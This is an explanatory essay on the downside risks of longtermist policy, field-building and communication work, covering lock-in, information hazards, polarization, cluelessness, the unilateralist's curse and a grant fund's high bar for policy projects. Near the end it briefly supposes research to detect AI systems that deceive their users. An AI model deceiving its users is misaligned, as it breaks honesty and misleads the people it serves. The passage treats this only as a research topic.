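# Weighing longtermist policy work against its downside risks

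## What longtermist policy work is and how it can do harm

Longtermism, as the philosopher William MacAskill defines it, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good with limited money and time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* gives the three ideas behind it: future people matter morally, there could be a very large number of them, and people alive now can affect how good or bad the future is. MacAskill reserves the term "strong longtermism" for the bolder claim that the long-run future is *the* key priority. The weaker view is enough to motivate a career in pandemic prevention or AI regulation.

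Many longtermists try to act through governments and other institutions. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue in *Longtermist political philosophy* that the usual case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. They call the resulting position "institutional longtermism", the view that people should treat the long-term future as a key moral priority when they build or shape institutions.

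Three kinds of activity follow from this. The first is policy work, which means trying to change what governments and similar bodies do. Sam Hilton, later research director of the charity incubator AIM, spent some months before March 2021 writing a policy paper and talking to British politicians and civil servants about how the state assesses large risks. The government then published its Integrated Review, a statement of security and foreign policy, in which it committed to reviewing how it assesses risk. The National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton, but Hilton found it hard to know how much difference the advice had made.

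Field-building means drawing people, money and institutions into work on a problem. One example is a one-week, in-person training programme in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Charbel Raphael reports that about 186 of the 340 alumni assessed now work in the field. Alumni have also founded at least 12 local communities.

Large-scale communication presents an idea to a wide public. In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes how, in its early days, it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, especially in finance, in order to donate. The organisation thought this was a good option but wasn't confident it was the best one, and it took an opportunity for easy publicity.

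Any of these activities can leave the world worse off than it would otherwise have been, and a project's downside risk is the chance that this happens.

### Harm and the counterfactual

That definition compares a project's outcome with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the project not gone ahead. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who comes across an injured pedestrian, says they know first aid and takes charge. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees this and doesn't call. The student's first aid may be useful in itself, but the patient is still worse off because an experienced doctor would otherwise have treated them.

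A project that does some good also does net harm if its money and staff would otherwise have gone to something better. 80,000 Hours thinks this danger is greatest when the founder is an unusually good salesperson. For the training programme, Raphael cites a best estimate that about half of the alumni's work would not have happened without it. Such estimates are hard to check because nobody can observe what the alumni would have done otherwise.

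A project can also look better when compared with what would have happened without it. A flawed law may be better than the one that would have passed in its place, and if knowledgeable people stay out of a debate, others will write the policy.

*Counterproductive altruism* argues that a class of projects can be harmful on the whole even if almost every project in it is beneficial, because a few very bad outcomes may outweigh the rest. Suppose nine campaigns each do one unit of good and a tenth does twenty units of harm. Together they do eleven units of net harm, though anyone who looked at only one campaign would probably see a success.

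### The main downside risks

The researcher Michael Aird wrote *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* quickly, for a few fellows of the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, and mostly collected existing ideas. Aird names seven dangers but says little about how each arises. The 80,000 Hours article and an earlier guide by Hilton (2019), *Managing risk in the EA policy space*, contain much of that detail.

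Aird begins with the risk of locking in bad policies. Lock-in means that an early choice of rule, framing or institution has become hard to change. After passing a law, a legislature may not return to the subject for years, and in the meantime officials and companies adapt to the law and gain reasons to defend it. Hilton adds that even a good policy could prevent a better one, but doubts that this is a major risk in most situations.

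An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Aird is mainly concerned with attention hazards, in which publicity points people towards a danger. For example, someone new to a field might publicly warn that a technology could be used as a weapon, hoping that policymakers will respond, and alert a person who wants such a weapon. Hilton warns that campaigners may also help to start an arms race if they tell ministers that a technology is within reach and would give its owner a decisive advantage.

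Projects can also advance risky research without revealing anything dangerous. Aird gives some kinds of AI hardware and biotechnology as examples of such research. A course that teaches people enough to make such a technology safer also teaches them much of what they need to build it, and a campaign about its importance can make working on it look exciting.

Polarization makes a policy, an idea or a whole community partisan. Hilton points out that if one major party takes up a cause, other parties may push hard in the opposite direction. The risk is higher near an election and lower when a politician proposes an idea associated with the other side, such as a left-wing politician proposing a right-wing idea.

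Bad first impressions, or "poisoning the well", harm later advocates of the same cause. 80,000 Hours imagines a founder who pitches a new cause to every millionaire likely to fund it before thinking through the objections. The donors decline and are then less willing to meet anyone else with a similar plan. This damage is hard to detect in politics because senior figures who were unimpressed rarely explain why.

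Aird's next item is the spread of "sticky" but poor framings. A framing may be inaccurate, misleading or unappealing, or may focus attention on the wrong things, and it is sticky if it is hard to dislodge once prominent. For example, many people still think earning to give is 80,000 Hours' top recommendation, even though the organisation has since issued several statements that most people should not do it. Such framings persist because most people only ever give an organisation a moment's attention, and journalists draw on what earlier journalists wrote. *MichaelA's Quick takes* provides some experimental support for this stickiness, quoting psychological research in which people went on relying on retracted information even when they remembered the retraction. A specific warning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Those experiments concerned false claims, so they are only suggestive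 about framings that are merely unhelpful.

The last danger is drawing more people into a topic. Some newcomers may be selfish or reckless, but Aird's worry extends to anyone without unusually good intentions and judgment, because a small, careful group loses its outsized influence as more people join. This is the most disputable of the seven dangers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety has excluded the public by design and relied on closed-door meetings between researchers, executives and policymakers. Keeping a field small protects it only if the people already in it have good judgment, and if they are wrong, newcomers may be the ones to correct them.

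Asya Bergal, a grant-maker, drew up an overlapping list of risks for projects that deal with policymakers, which Aird later added to the notes. It includes harmful policies, partisanship and the impression that people who care about the long-term future are off-putting, unrealistic or incompetent. Bergal's main addition is "taking up the space", meaning that later groups with long-term requests may feel pressure to work through the existing project or coordinate with it. 80,000 Hours calls a similar effect "crowding out" and cites itself as an example, because its announcement that it would research high-impact careers delayed others in effective altruism from starting a similar project. The most avoidable case is when somebody announces a project, which deters competitors, but never really gets it going.

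### Fragile fields

These dangers are more serious in some fields than in others. 80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe because the field is enormous, has an established reputation and often produces measurable results. It considers work on preventing human extinction riskier, and thinks policy and strategy for advanced AI may be the riskiest area it recommends.

Several features make a field fragile in this sense. If a field's reputation or direction isn't settled, a single project can set either one. If feedback is poor, people may continue a harmful plan because they can't tell it is failing. If experts have reached no consensus, outsiders tend to judge the problem by the people working on it. If the field has active opponents, they can use one group's mistake to discredit everyone on the same side. 80,000 Hours adds two more conditions: the field involves sensitive information,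 or things are already going unexpectedly well, so a random shock is more likely to hurt than help.

People may reject a good idea because they distrust the person promoting it, as happened with handwashing. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis realised that doctors could save patients by cleaning their hands, and infections on his unit fell sharply. After miscommunication and political quarrels within the hospital system, his colleagues came to see him as a crank and gave up the practice. Thousands of patients died of infection over the following decades. 80,000 Hours attributes much of the delay in adopting handwashing to Semmelweis's poor communication and poor relations with colleagues.

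80,000 Hours worries most about lock-in when a field is young and small, and much less once it is large. AI safety has probably grown enough to reduce this risk somewhat. As more and larger organizations have become involved, any one longtermist group has become less able to shape the debate, for better or worse. Their involvement also brings stronger opponents, so the risk of partisanship may now deserve more attention than the risk of making a bad first impression.

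### Patching, and who needs to worry

Aird meant the list to help people avoid harmful projects and improve good ones by "patching the downsides". A patch is a change to a project that reduces its expected harm while keeping most of its benefit. The list is not a case against policy work. Aird thinks some policy work should already be happening, and more should happen over time.

Hilton's guide offers several:

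- speak of an "AI gold rush" rather than an "AI arms race"
- avoid formal ties to organisations that the project doesn't need
- prefer policies that already work in another country or a similar field
- design the policy together with the civil servants responsible for it
- consider delay if useful research is likely soon.

Patches have drawbacks, however. A proposal that stays close to existing practice may be too modest for a new problem, and an interested politician may be gone before a delay ends. Even a change of name can do harm. *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* describes organisations moving from the language of longtermism to that of "global catastrophic risks", and guesses that they did so almost entirely for public relations. It predicts that the new label might attract more resources but harm both longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes and clear thinking within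 the community.

80,000 Hours is stricter than Aird. If one option might do great harm and the others would not, it advises dropping that option first and then choosing the most promising of the rest, because a judgment like "large costs, but larger benefits" depends on getting the details of an estimate right, and the estimate is probably wrong. It concedes that the options with the most upside often have the biggest downsides too, so the rule will not always settle the choice. It also warns of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of well-meaning actors to take harmful steps too often when any one of them can act alone. Aird also points to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more.

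How much of this care a person needs depends on their position. Hilton had met researchers who were afraid to make any policy suggestion, and also inexperienced people planning campaigns that could do real damage. The 2019 guide gives them different advice:

| Who | Hilton's advice |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Make suggestions and talk to officials. The ideas may well be terrible, but without a platform most likely no one is listening. |
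| Campaigners and people with access to power | Consider each risk in depth, in proportion to the audience. A meeting with a junior official needs less caution than one with the Prime Minister. |
| Funders | Pay for policy work, accept that some risk will remain, and consult people with policy experience. |

Hilton argues that most of the risk lies in how, when and to whom someone proposes a policy, so even a large policy change can be low-risk. Longer gaps between elections would be a large structural change, but proposing them would be low-risk if there were good evidence that they improve policymaking. Hilton also separates ordinary drawbacks from doubts about whether a policy helps at all. A land value tax will burden some pensioners, which is an ordinary drawback to weigh against its benefits. A campaign for slower-growing breeds of chicken raises the more serious doubt, because the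 change might significantly raise or significantly lower the birds' welfare. Hilton describes the guide as a collection of opinions and anecdotes, mostly from British experience, and its reassurance to researchers is weakest on information hazards.

### What AI safety has added

These worries have since been applied mainly to AI. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) repeats several of Aird's points: regulation can be bad, activism can polarize, and safety work can speed up the development of more capable AI. It also lists risks that are not in Aird's notes. Weak or misleading research can contribute to "safety-washing", in which a company looks careful without being so. As the field grows and becomes more professional, its members may lose some of their integrity. Attempts to control AI systems could make our relationship with them adversarial, and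 could wrong them if they matter morally. Preventing a takeover by AI may also make a takeover by a human group more likely, which might be worse. In the LessWrong comments on the list, Schmied says that all of these points were known in principle several years ago.

The possibility of human takeover divides people who otherwise agree. Having only a few AI companies would make regulation and coordination easier, but it would also leave a very powerful technology in few hands. In *Quotes*, a collection of recent statements on how safety work can backfire, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes this tension. The interviewer Rob Wiblin explains that it is hard to resolve because well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Concentrating power may look justified if the chance is 1 in 2, but it creates more danger than it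 removes if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

The collection also includes an argument by the writer Wei Dai that even successful research can do harm. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to release an AI system while it has a safety problem they understand. Solving that problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on problems they don't understand or haven't noticed. The argument depends on leaders actually delaying release because of the problems they understand. If they would release the system anyway, fixing one of those problems simply makes it safer.

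Estimates of whether this work does more good than harm are close to even. Schmied tentatively puts the chance that AI safety work has so far done more good than harm at perhaps 60%. In an October 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Wiblin suggested odds of about 60 to 40 that some current projects will do more good than harm over the next 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic and has a financial stake in it through marriage, thought the odds for a single project were worse than 51 to 49 over the whole long-run future. That is close to cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad.

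Karnofsky was more hopeful about the field as a whole, and agreed that doubling all of the work would probably have better odds than that. The odds improve with the number of projects. If every project had a 51% chance of doing good, all were equally important, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that the good ones outnumber the bad would be about 58% with 101 projects and about 98% with 10,001. Real projects are not independent, since people in one field read the same arguments and can share the same mistake, so the actual gain from having more projects is smaller.

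## How to decide whether to act, wait or repair a plan

A group that has spotted a possible harm in its plan can go ahead, change the plan, wait for more information or give up. The usual way to compare these choices is by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An invented project illustrates the method and its problems.

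### Acting now, with and without a patch

Suppose a small group could campaign for a new safety law. With probability 0.6 the law works and does 100 units of good. Otherwise it entrenches a weak standard and does 80 units of harm. Doing nothing counts as zero. Campaigning now is therefore worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28.

Now suppose the group adds a clause under which the law expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. This patch costs a tenth of the benefit, because a good law may lapse, and halves the harm, because a bad one may lapse too. The patched campaign is worth

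0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 40 = 38.

The group gives up 6 units of expected benefit and avoids 16 units of expected harm. If the probability of success were above 0.8, the patch would reduce expected benefit by more than it reduced expected harm.

Even the repaired campaign has a 40% chance of leaving the world worse off. 80,000 Hours' stricter rule is to discard any option that might do great harm. That rule could exclude both versions of the campaign, depending on how much harm counts as great.

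### What waiting is worth

Suppose instead that the group can wait to learn whether the law would help, and campaign only if it would. It can then drop the patch. If the policy window stays open, waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. This is 32 more than campaigning now without the patch, and the difference is the option value of waiting.

The opportunity may disappear, however, if an election brings in a hostile government or a rival bill passes. If q is the probability of this, waiting is worth 60(1 − q). That is more than the unpatched campaign's 28 when q is below about 0.53, but more than the patched campaign's 38 only when q is below about 0.37. At q = 0.45, for example, waiting is worth 33, so a group that never looks for a patch would wait when it should have repaired the plan and gone ahead.

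These figures assume that waiting settles the question. More often, the group gets a study or an expert's opinion that may be wrong. The table shows the results if the new evidence is right only some of the time and the group then picks the best version of the campaign or drops it.

| Chance that the new evidence is right | Value of waiting if the window stays open | Waiting beats the patched campaign if q is below |
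|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 42 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 38 | never |

At 70%, the evidence is worthless because the group would run the patched campaign whatever it learned. Even a discouraging result would leave the campaign with a small positive value. Information has value only if some possible finding would change the decision, so a group that wants to delay should be able to name such a finding.

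Evidence in this kind of work is likely to be weak. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that fail to help without anyone noticing. A project's users, citations and funding show only that people have adopted it. A company that makes a bad product eventually sees its sales fall, but AI safety has no equivalent signal. Unless a relevant trial or piece of research is already under way, waiting a year may produce little besides more opinions.

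Option value also depends on who makes the later choice. Karnofsky says in the 80,000 Hours interview that option value is "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A company that keeps its options open will choose among them itself, but someone who gives a government a new power doesn't know who will be in office when it is used or what they will want. Suppose the campaigners secure such a power for the government, which uses it in half the cases where it would help and all the cases where it would do harm. The expected value is 0.5 × 60 − 32 = −2, so creating the power does more harm than good on average.

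### When nobody can justify the probabilities

The probability of 0.6 was invented, and an estimate in a real case might have little more evidence behind it. Under deep uncertainty, a group may only be able to say that the chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.7.

| Chance of success | Unpatched campaign | Patched campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −8 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 38 |
| 0.7 | 46 | 51 |

The campaign has a negative value if its chance of success is below about 0.44 without the patch, or below about 0.31 with it. Two colleagues who put that chance at 0.4 and 0.7 would disagree about the original plan, but both would prefer the patched plan to the original and to doing nothing, so they can act without settling their argument. They may still disagree about whether to wait for a certain answer. For the colleague who believes the chance is 0.4, waiting beats the patched campaign if q is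 below 0.7. For the other, q must be below about 0.27.

Analysts use a method called robust decision-making for long-term problems such as flood protection. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), describes how they compare policies across many plausible futures, use the results to design new policies, such as a different arrangement of flood walls, and then test again. This is close to patching, except that the analysts look for weaknesses systematically.

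The decision rule often used with this method is "robust satisficing", which means choosing a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss two challenges to it. The first is that the rule may seem sensible only because people quietly rely on probabilities they claim not to have. The second is that it is unclear why anyone should settle for "well enough" when they could look for the best option and count robustness as one of its merits.

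The first challenge applies to the campaign. The patched version is positive across the range only because the range goes no lower than 0.4. At 0.3 it is worth −1. Excluding 0.3 as too pessimistic is a judgment about probability.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

So far the calculation has included only the effects the group thought of. Greaves considers the rest in *Cluelessness*. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you both reach every later point on your journeys at a different time. You delay other people by a few seconds, and some of them conceive different children than they otherwise would have. Those children's actions then change the lives of others.

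Greaves argues that such effects neither fade nor cancel out. If an act has n independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n. Nobody can then be much more than 50% confident that an act will have better total consequences than the alternative.

Greaves thinks this problem, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might not helping her. We should give the two possibilities equal probabilities, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping.

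Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to think that each of two acts will have the better unforeseen effects, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's example is giving out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to give them equal weight.

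Policy work has the same structure. Officials might learn from our safety law how to regulate a dangerous technology well, or the law might give them a power that a later government abuses. It might make careful companies safer, or slow them down while careless ones move ahead.

One response is to replace the single probability for each outcome with a set that includes every assignment the evidence allows. Greaves explores this idea without endorsing it. She allows that the simpler answer may be right, which is that people should settle on some probabilities and choose by expected value.

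Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines such sets with the "maximality rule", under which you must prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability assignment in the set. He applies the rule to two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant one sick child's wish. Mogensen argues that a donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer either charity to the other, because the indirect effects are so large and obscure. *Brief notes on key limitations* (2024), one reader's response, says that even this understates how deep our uncertainty is.

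The patched campaign passes Mogensen's test if the group counts only foreseen effects, because it beats both doing nothing and the original plan at every probability from 0.4 to 0.7. But if the expected value of its unforeseen effects could be anywhere from −30 to +30, its total expected value ranges from −18 to 81, and the rule no longer requires the group to act.

A patch reduces the harms that somebody has thought of, but it can't make a project safe against the others, and it has unforeseen effects of its own. The expiry clause might force a renewal vote in an election year and turn the law into a partisan issue. It might also get legislators into the habit of reviewing technical laws, which would be useful far beyond this one. At a 0.7 chance of success, the patched plan is only 5 units better than the original, so an unforeseen harm of more than 5 units would make the original plan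 better.

This doesn't mean that the group should do nothing. Inaction has unforeseen effects too, and the maximality rule permits both inaction and the campaign without requiring either. The group can also compare two versions of the campaign more easily than it can compare campaigning with doing nothing, because most of the unforeseen effects of passing a law are the same with or without an expiry clause.

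*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide called "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and choosing on the basis of the others. The paper illustrates this with invented numbers for Mogensen's two charities. A donation for bednets is worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die, and a donation for wishes is worth 1 to a child who gets one. Future people lose 100 if natural resources run out and gain 50 otherwise. The chance of running out is 0.3 if the donor pays for a wish, but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor pays for bednets.

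The total expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the bednets, so neither is clearly better. If the donor brackets the future, the bednets are better by 10 to 1.

This can be done "bottom-up" or "top-down". The bottom-up version removes every beneficiary for whom the better option is unclear and decides by those who remain. The top-down version looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can favour an option that turns out worse in every possible state of the world. Both versions can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Someone with such preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off with no gain in return, and the paper proposes a rule for sequences of choices to prevent this.

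Bracketing gives longtermists little help. If the group is clueless about the law's effects on the far future, it must set those effects aside and consider only nearer ones, such as fewer accidents over the next few years. The paper concludes that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits. Bracketing may also weaken the case for waiting. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, notes that the value of information can be set aside too.

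No answer to cluelessness is generally accepted. The campaign's score of 38 is still useful for comparing plans, but it depends on a choice about what to leave out.

### When several people could act

The example assumed that one group decides. Often several groups could launch the same project, and each decides for itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how the unilateralist's curse then arises, even if nobody's judgment is biased.

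Let V be the true value of a project. Each of N judges estimates it with an independent random error, and a judge who gets a positive estimate goes ahead. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. A judge approves when the error is larger than −V, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V). All N judges decline with probability F(−V)^N. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

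P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the project is worth −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each judge then has a 16% chance of approving it by mistake. The chance that at least one judge approves is about 50% with four judges and about 82% (1 − 0.841^10) with ten. The judges' average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic judge decides whether the project goes ahead. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

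The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be a real case. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion. He guessed that other scientists could discover this too, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later believed he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether telling them was a mistake.

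The same mathematics applies when each judge has a veto, except that the group then acts too rarely instead of too often. If a project is worth +1, each judge has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so at least one of ten judges will veto it about 82% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, although many of its vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes. A funder that lets any of its advisers turn down a grant has the same problem on a smaller scale.

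Intermediate rules do much better than either extreme. This table applies the same assumptions to ten judges.

| Rule | A project worth −1 goes ahead | A project worth +1 is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge can launch it | 82% | almost never |
| Any judge can launch it, but only with an estimate above 1 | 21% | 0.1% |
| Three judges must approve | 20% | almost never |
| Six judges must approve | 0.2% | 1% |
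| All ten must approve | almost never | 82% |

The higher bar in the second row works even if the judges don't communicate. Bostrom and colleagues reason that each judge should estimate the project's value assuming that everyone else has considered it and rejected it. The right bar depends on the number of judges and on how common good projects are. In their example, where good and bad projects are equally common, the best bar is 0.54 for two judges and 1 for four.

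Real judges make correlated errors because they read the same reports and talk to the same people. If half of the variance in each judge's error is common to all of them, the chance that at least one of ten approves the harmful project falls from 82% to about 54%. If they all made the same error, it would be 16%, as with one judge. But shared errors make voting less reliable. With half the variance in common, the chance that at least six judges approve the project rises from 0.2% to about 8%. A vote among ten people from one research community therefore provides much less protection than a vote among ten people with different training and sources.

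Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less often. They suggest several ways to follow it. Potential actors can share their evidence, although this may be impossible if the evidence is dangerous to spread. They can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

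If a group deciding whether to launch a project gives a vote only to people who could launch it, it leaves out many of the people most likely to object. Some people can't launch the project because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the skills or contacts.

One objection to the whole principle is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and probably would not have done so if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* discusses the admission by Bostrom and colleagues that conformity might not have improved history overall. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for it.

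So a group needs to know which error is more likely in its situation. A bill usually has to get past committees, a legislature and an executive, and many people have a chance to stop it. A public warning about a dangerous technology needs only one author, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. A group therefore has a much stronger reason to check with others before publishing a warning than before proposing a bill.

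### Acting early without getting stuck

Waiting for more knowledge can also make a problem harder to fix. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

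Australia's rabbits, another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, show the same pattern outside technology. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. A few days' shooting could probably have undone the release then. By the time everyone could see the damage, the rabbits had spread across large areas of farmland.

In the campaign example, the Collingridge dilemma means the evidence improves over time while the window closes. Suppose that after one year the evidence is 80% reliable and there is a 10% chance that the window has closed. After three years, the figures are 90% and 40%. Waiting one year is worth about 37, and waiting three is worth about 30. Both are better than the unpatched campaign, at 28, but worse than the patched one, at 38.

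Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. An expiry clause makes a law easier to correct, but opponents can also use it to get rid of a good law. Some acts cannot be made reversible.

A related idea is the "low-regret" policy, where regret is the gap between a choice's result and the best available result. If the law turns out to be harmful, the regret is 80 for the unpatched campaign and 40 for the patched one. If the law would have worked, the regret is 100 for doing nothing and 10 for the patched campaign. The patched campaign's worst-case regret is therefore 40, the smallest of the three.

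A recent example concerns the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately "pacing" this work. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responded in a 2026 report that some preparation was justified, although it was unsure how much automation would speed up AI progress or how serious the risks were. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that they aren't certain pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly.

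They therefore looked for steps that would be worth taking either way. Each had to meet five conditions:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

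One of the 23 recommendations is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI. CAISI would also write non-binding guidelines for what should happen if AI systems pass certain danger thresholds. Other recommendations would fund verification technology, which would let rival countries check how each other's AI chips are being used without seeing sensitive data. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this. They warn that without this technology, a government that wanted to slow down a few dangerous activities might have to stop much more.

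This kind of preparation can make waiting a better choice. Suppose the window in our example has a 50% chance of closing, so waiting is worth 30 and the patched campaign is better. If the group could spend 5 units on drafting and research that reduced that chance to 20%, waiting would be worth 48 − 5 = 43, more than the patched campaign. The Institute for Progress makes a similar case for starting now. It expects politicians to adopt blunt measures, such as a ban on new data centres, if a crisis comes and nobody has a plan.

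Some of the 23 recommendations are safer than others. Voluntary guidelines are easy to abandon, and better protection against pandemics is useful whatever happens with AI. But the institute also wants to extend the US lead in AI, partly by providing enough electricity for data centres and making them easier to build. Someone who mainly fears that AI is advancing too fast could deeply regret that, and a finished data centre is hard to reverse. Karnofsky's doubt about option value also applies to a stronger CAISI with staff inside AI companies, because later governments would inherit it and nobody can be sure today that they will use it well.

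### How much to worry about doing harm

Karnofsky's reasons for thinking a single AI project is about as likely to do harm as good also apply to work that sounds harmless. For example, a researcher might find a way to detect AI systems that deceive their users, but the excitement could draw people away from another method that would have worked. Or the technique could work and help a small group seize power. Most work that involves policy also pushes towards either more or less central control of AI, and Karnofsky puts the chance that such a push is harmful at close to 50%.

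A project with near-even odds can still be a good bet. At exactly 50%, our campaign is worth 10 without the patch and 25 with it, because the possible benefit is larger than the possible harm. But the group can only calculate this if it knows how large both are, and the considerations that make Karnofsky unsure about the odds also make the sizes uncertain. Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on, though by a smaller margin than many colleagues do. Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, instead stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025, for reasons that Brinkman and colleagues compare to Karnofsky's.

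However, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, said in a 2021 online Q&A that for people seriously trying to do good, the chance that their work doesn't matter is typically far more important than the chance that it does harm. Christiano's reasoning was that changing the world a lot usually takes great effort, so people are unlikely to do it by accident. When Christiano tried to estimate the side effects that others worried about, they usually seemed too small to change the decision.

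Suppose instead that the campaign has only a one in ten chance of affecting anything. The value of acting now falls from 28 to 2.8, and the value of acting with the patch falls from 38 to 3.8. If the same staff could do 5 units of good elsewhere, they should drop the campaign in either form. Any months spent improving the expiry clause would have been wasted, which the group could have avoided by first asking whether anyone in the legislature was likely to listen.

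Christiano and Karnofsky disagree less than it first appears. Christiano accepts that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end, through effects nobody could have predicted. His claim is about predictable harms, the only ones that repairing a plan can address. Karnofsky thinks odds of 60 to 40 are more reasonable for work with a narrower aim.

Christiano also makes exceptions, sympathising with great caution in biosecurity, where it seems easier to make things worse than better. He says the calculation is also different for people trying to gain political power or defeat somebody else's plans. A good deal of policy work fits that description. Karnofsky observes that whatever someone tries to do in AI, some coalition is trying to do the opposite. A group that publishes a study of safety standards should probably worry most that nobody will read it. If it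 spends money to defeat a politician, it gives an opponent reasons to retaliate, so it should give much more attention to the possible harm.

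## A grant fund that set a high bar for policy projects

The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and gives them, mostly in small grants, to people who hope to improve the long-run future. It invited applications for policy analysis and advocacy, but in 2022 Sam Hilton, who wrote the guide to managing risk in policy work, argued in a public post that the fund almost never paid for new policy projects. Hilton suspected that other longtermist funders were just as reluctant, and that the way they tried to avoid harm was the cause.

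### How strong the complaint was

The fund had published only one grant for influencing policy, which went to Hilton in 2019 for an existing project. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, lists the grant at $62,000, out of $466,000 for 15 grantees that November (Habryka, 2019). Hilton knew of five rejected applications without having looked for any. One came from someone at an established think tank, three from groups that wanted to start similar organisations, and one from a group planning a mass campaign. All the applicants had seemed competent.

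Several applicants described puzzling replies. They were told that the managers saw serious risks but could not say what these were, or that an anonymous adviser had vetoed the grant. In some cases, the managers worried that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if they came to dislike it.

Hilton admitted that this evidence was circumstantial, since the fund might never have received a good policy proposal. Hilton didn't know what share of policy applicants succeeded, or how that compared with other fields. Hilton had also been an applicant. The published record also leaves out some grants. Habryka replied that almost everyone who applies for policy money asks the fund not to write about it, so the managers often pass good applications to private donors instead. Nobody disputed that the bar was higher, because the fund's staff had told Hilton about it and its head confirmed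 it in public.

### What the managers said

Asya Bergal, who ran the fund, distinguished research about policy from projects that deal directly with policymakers. The fund regularly paid for research, including work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and by doctoral students. Bergal set a much higher bar for contact with policymakers and defended doing so. The fund rarely made such grants, though she could think of three from the previous year, two of them to new projects.

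Her reasons included the risks on her list, such as partisanship and bad impressions. Because one clumsy project can damage others, she thought people already working in policy had a stake in each decision, and she relied heavily on their advice. But they disagreed with each other a surprising amount, so it mattered a great deal whom she asked.

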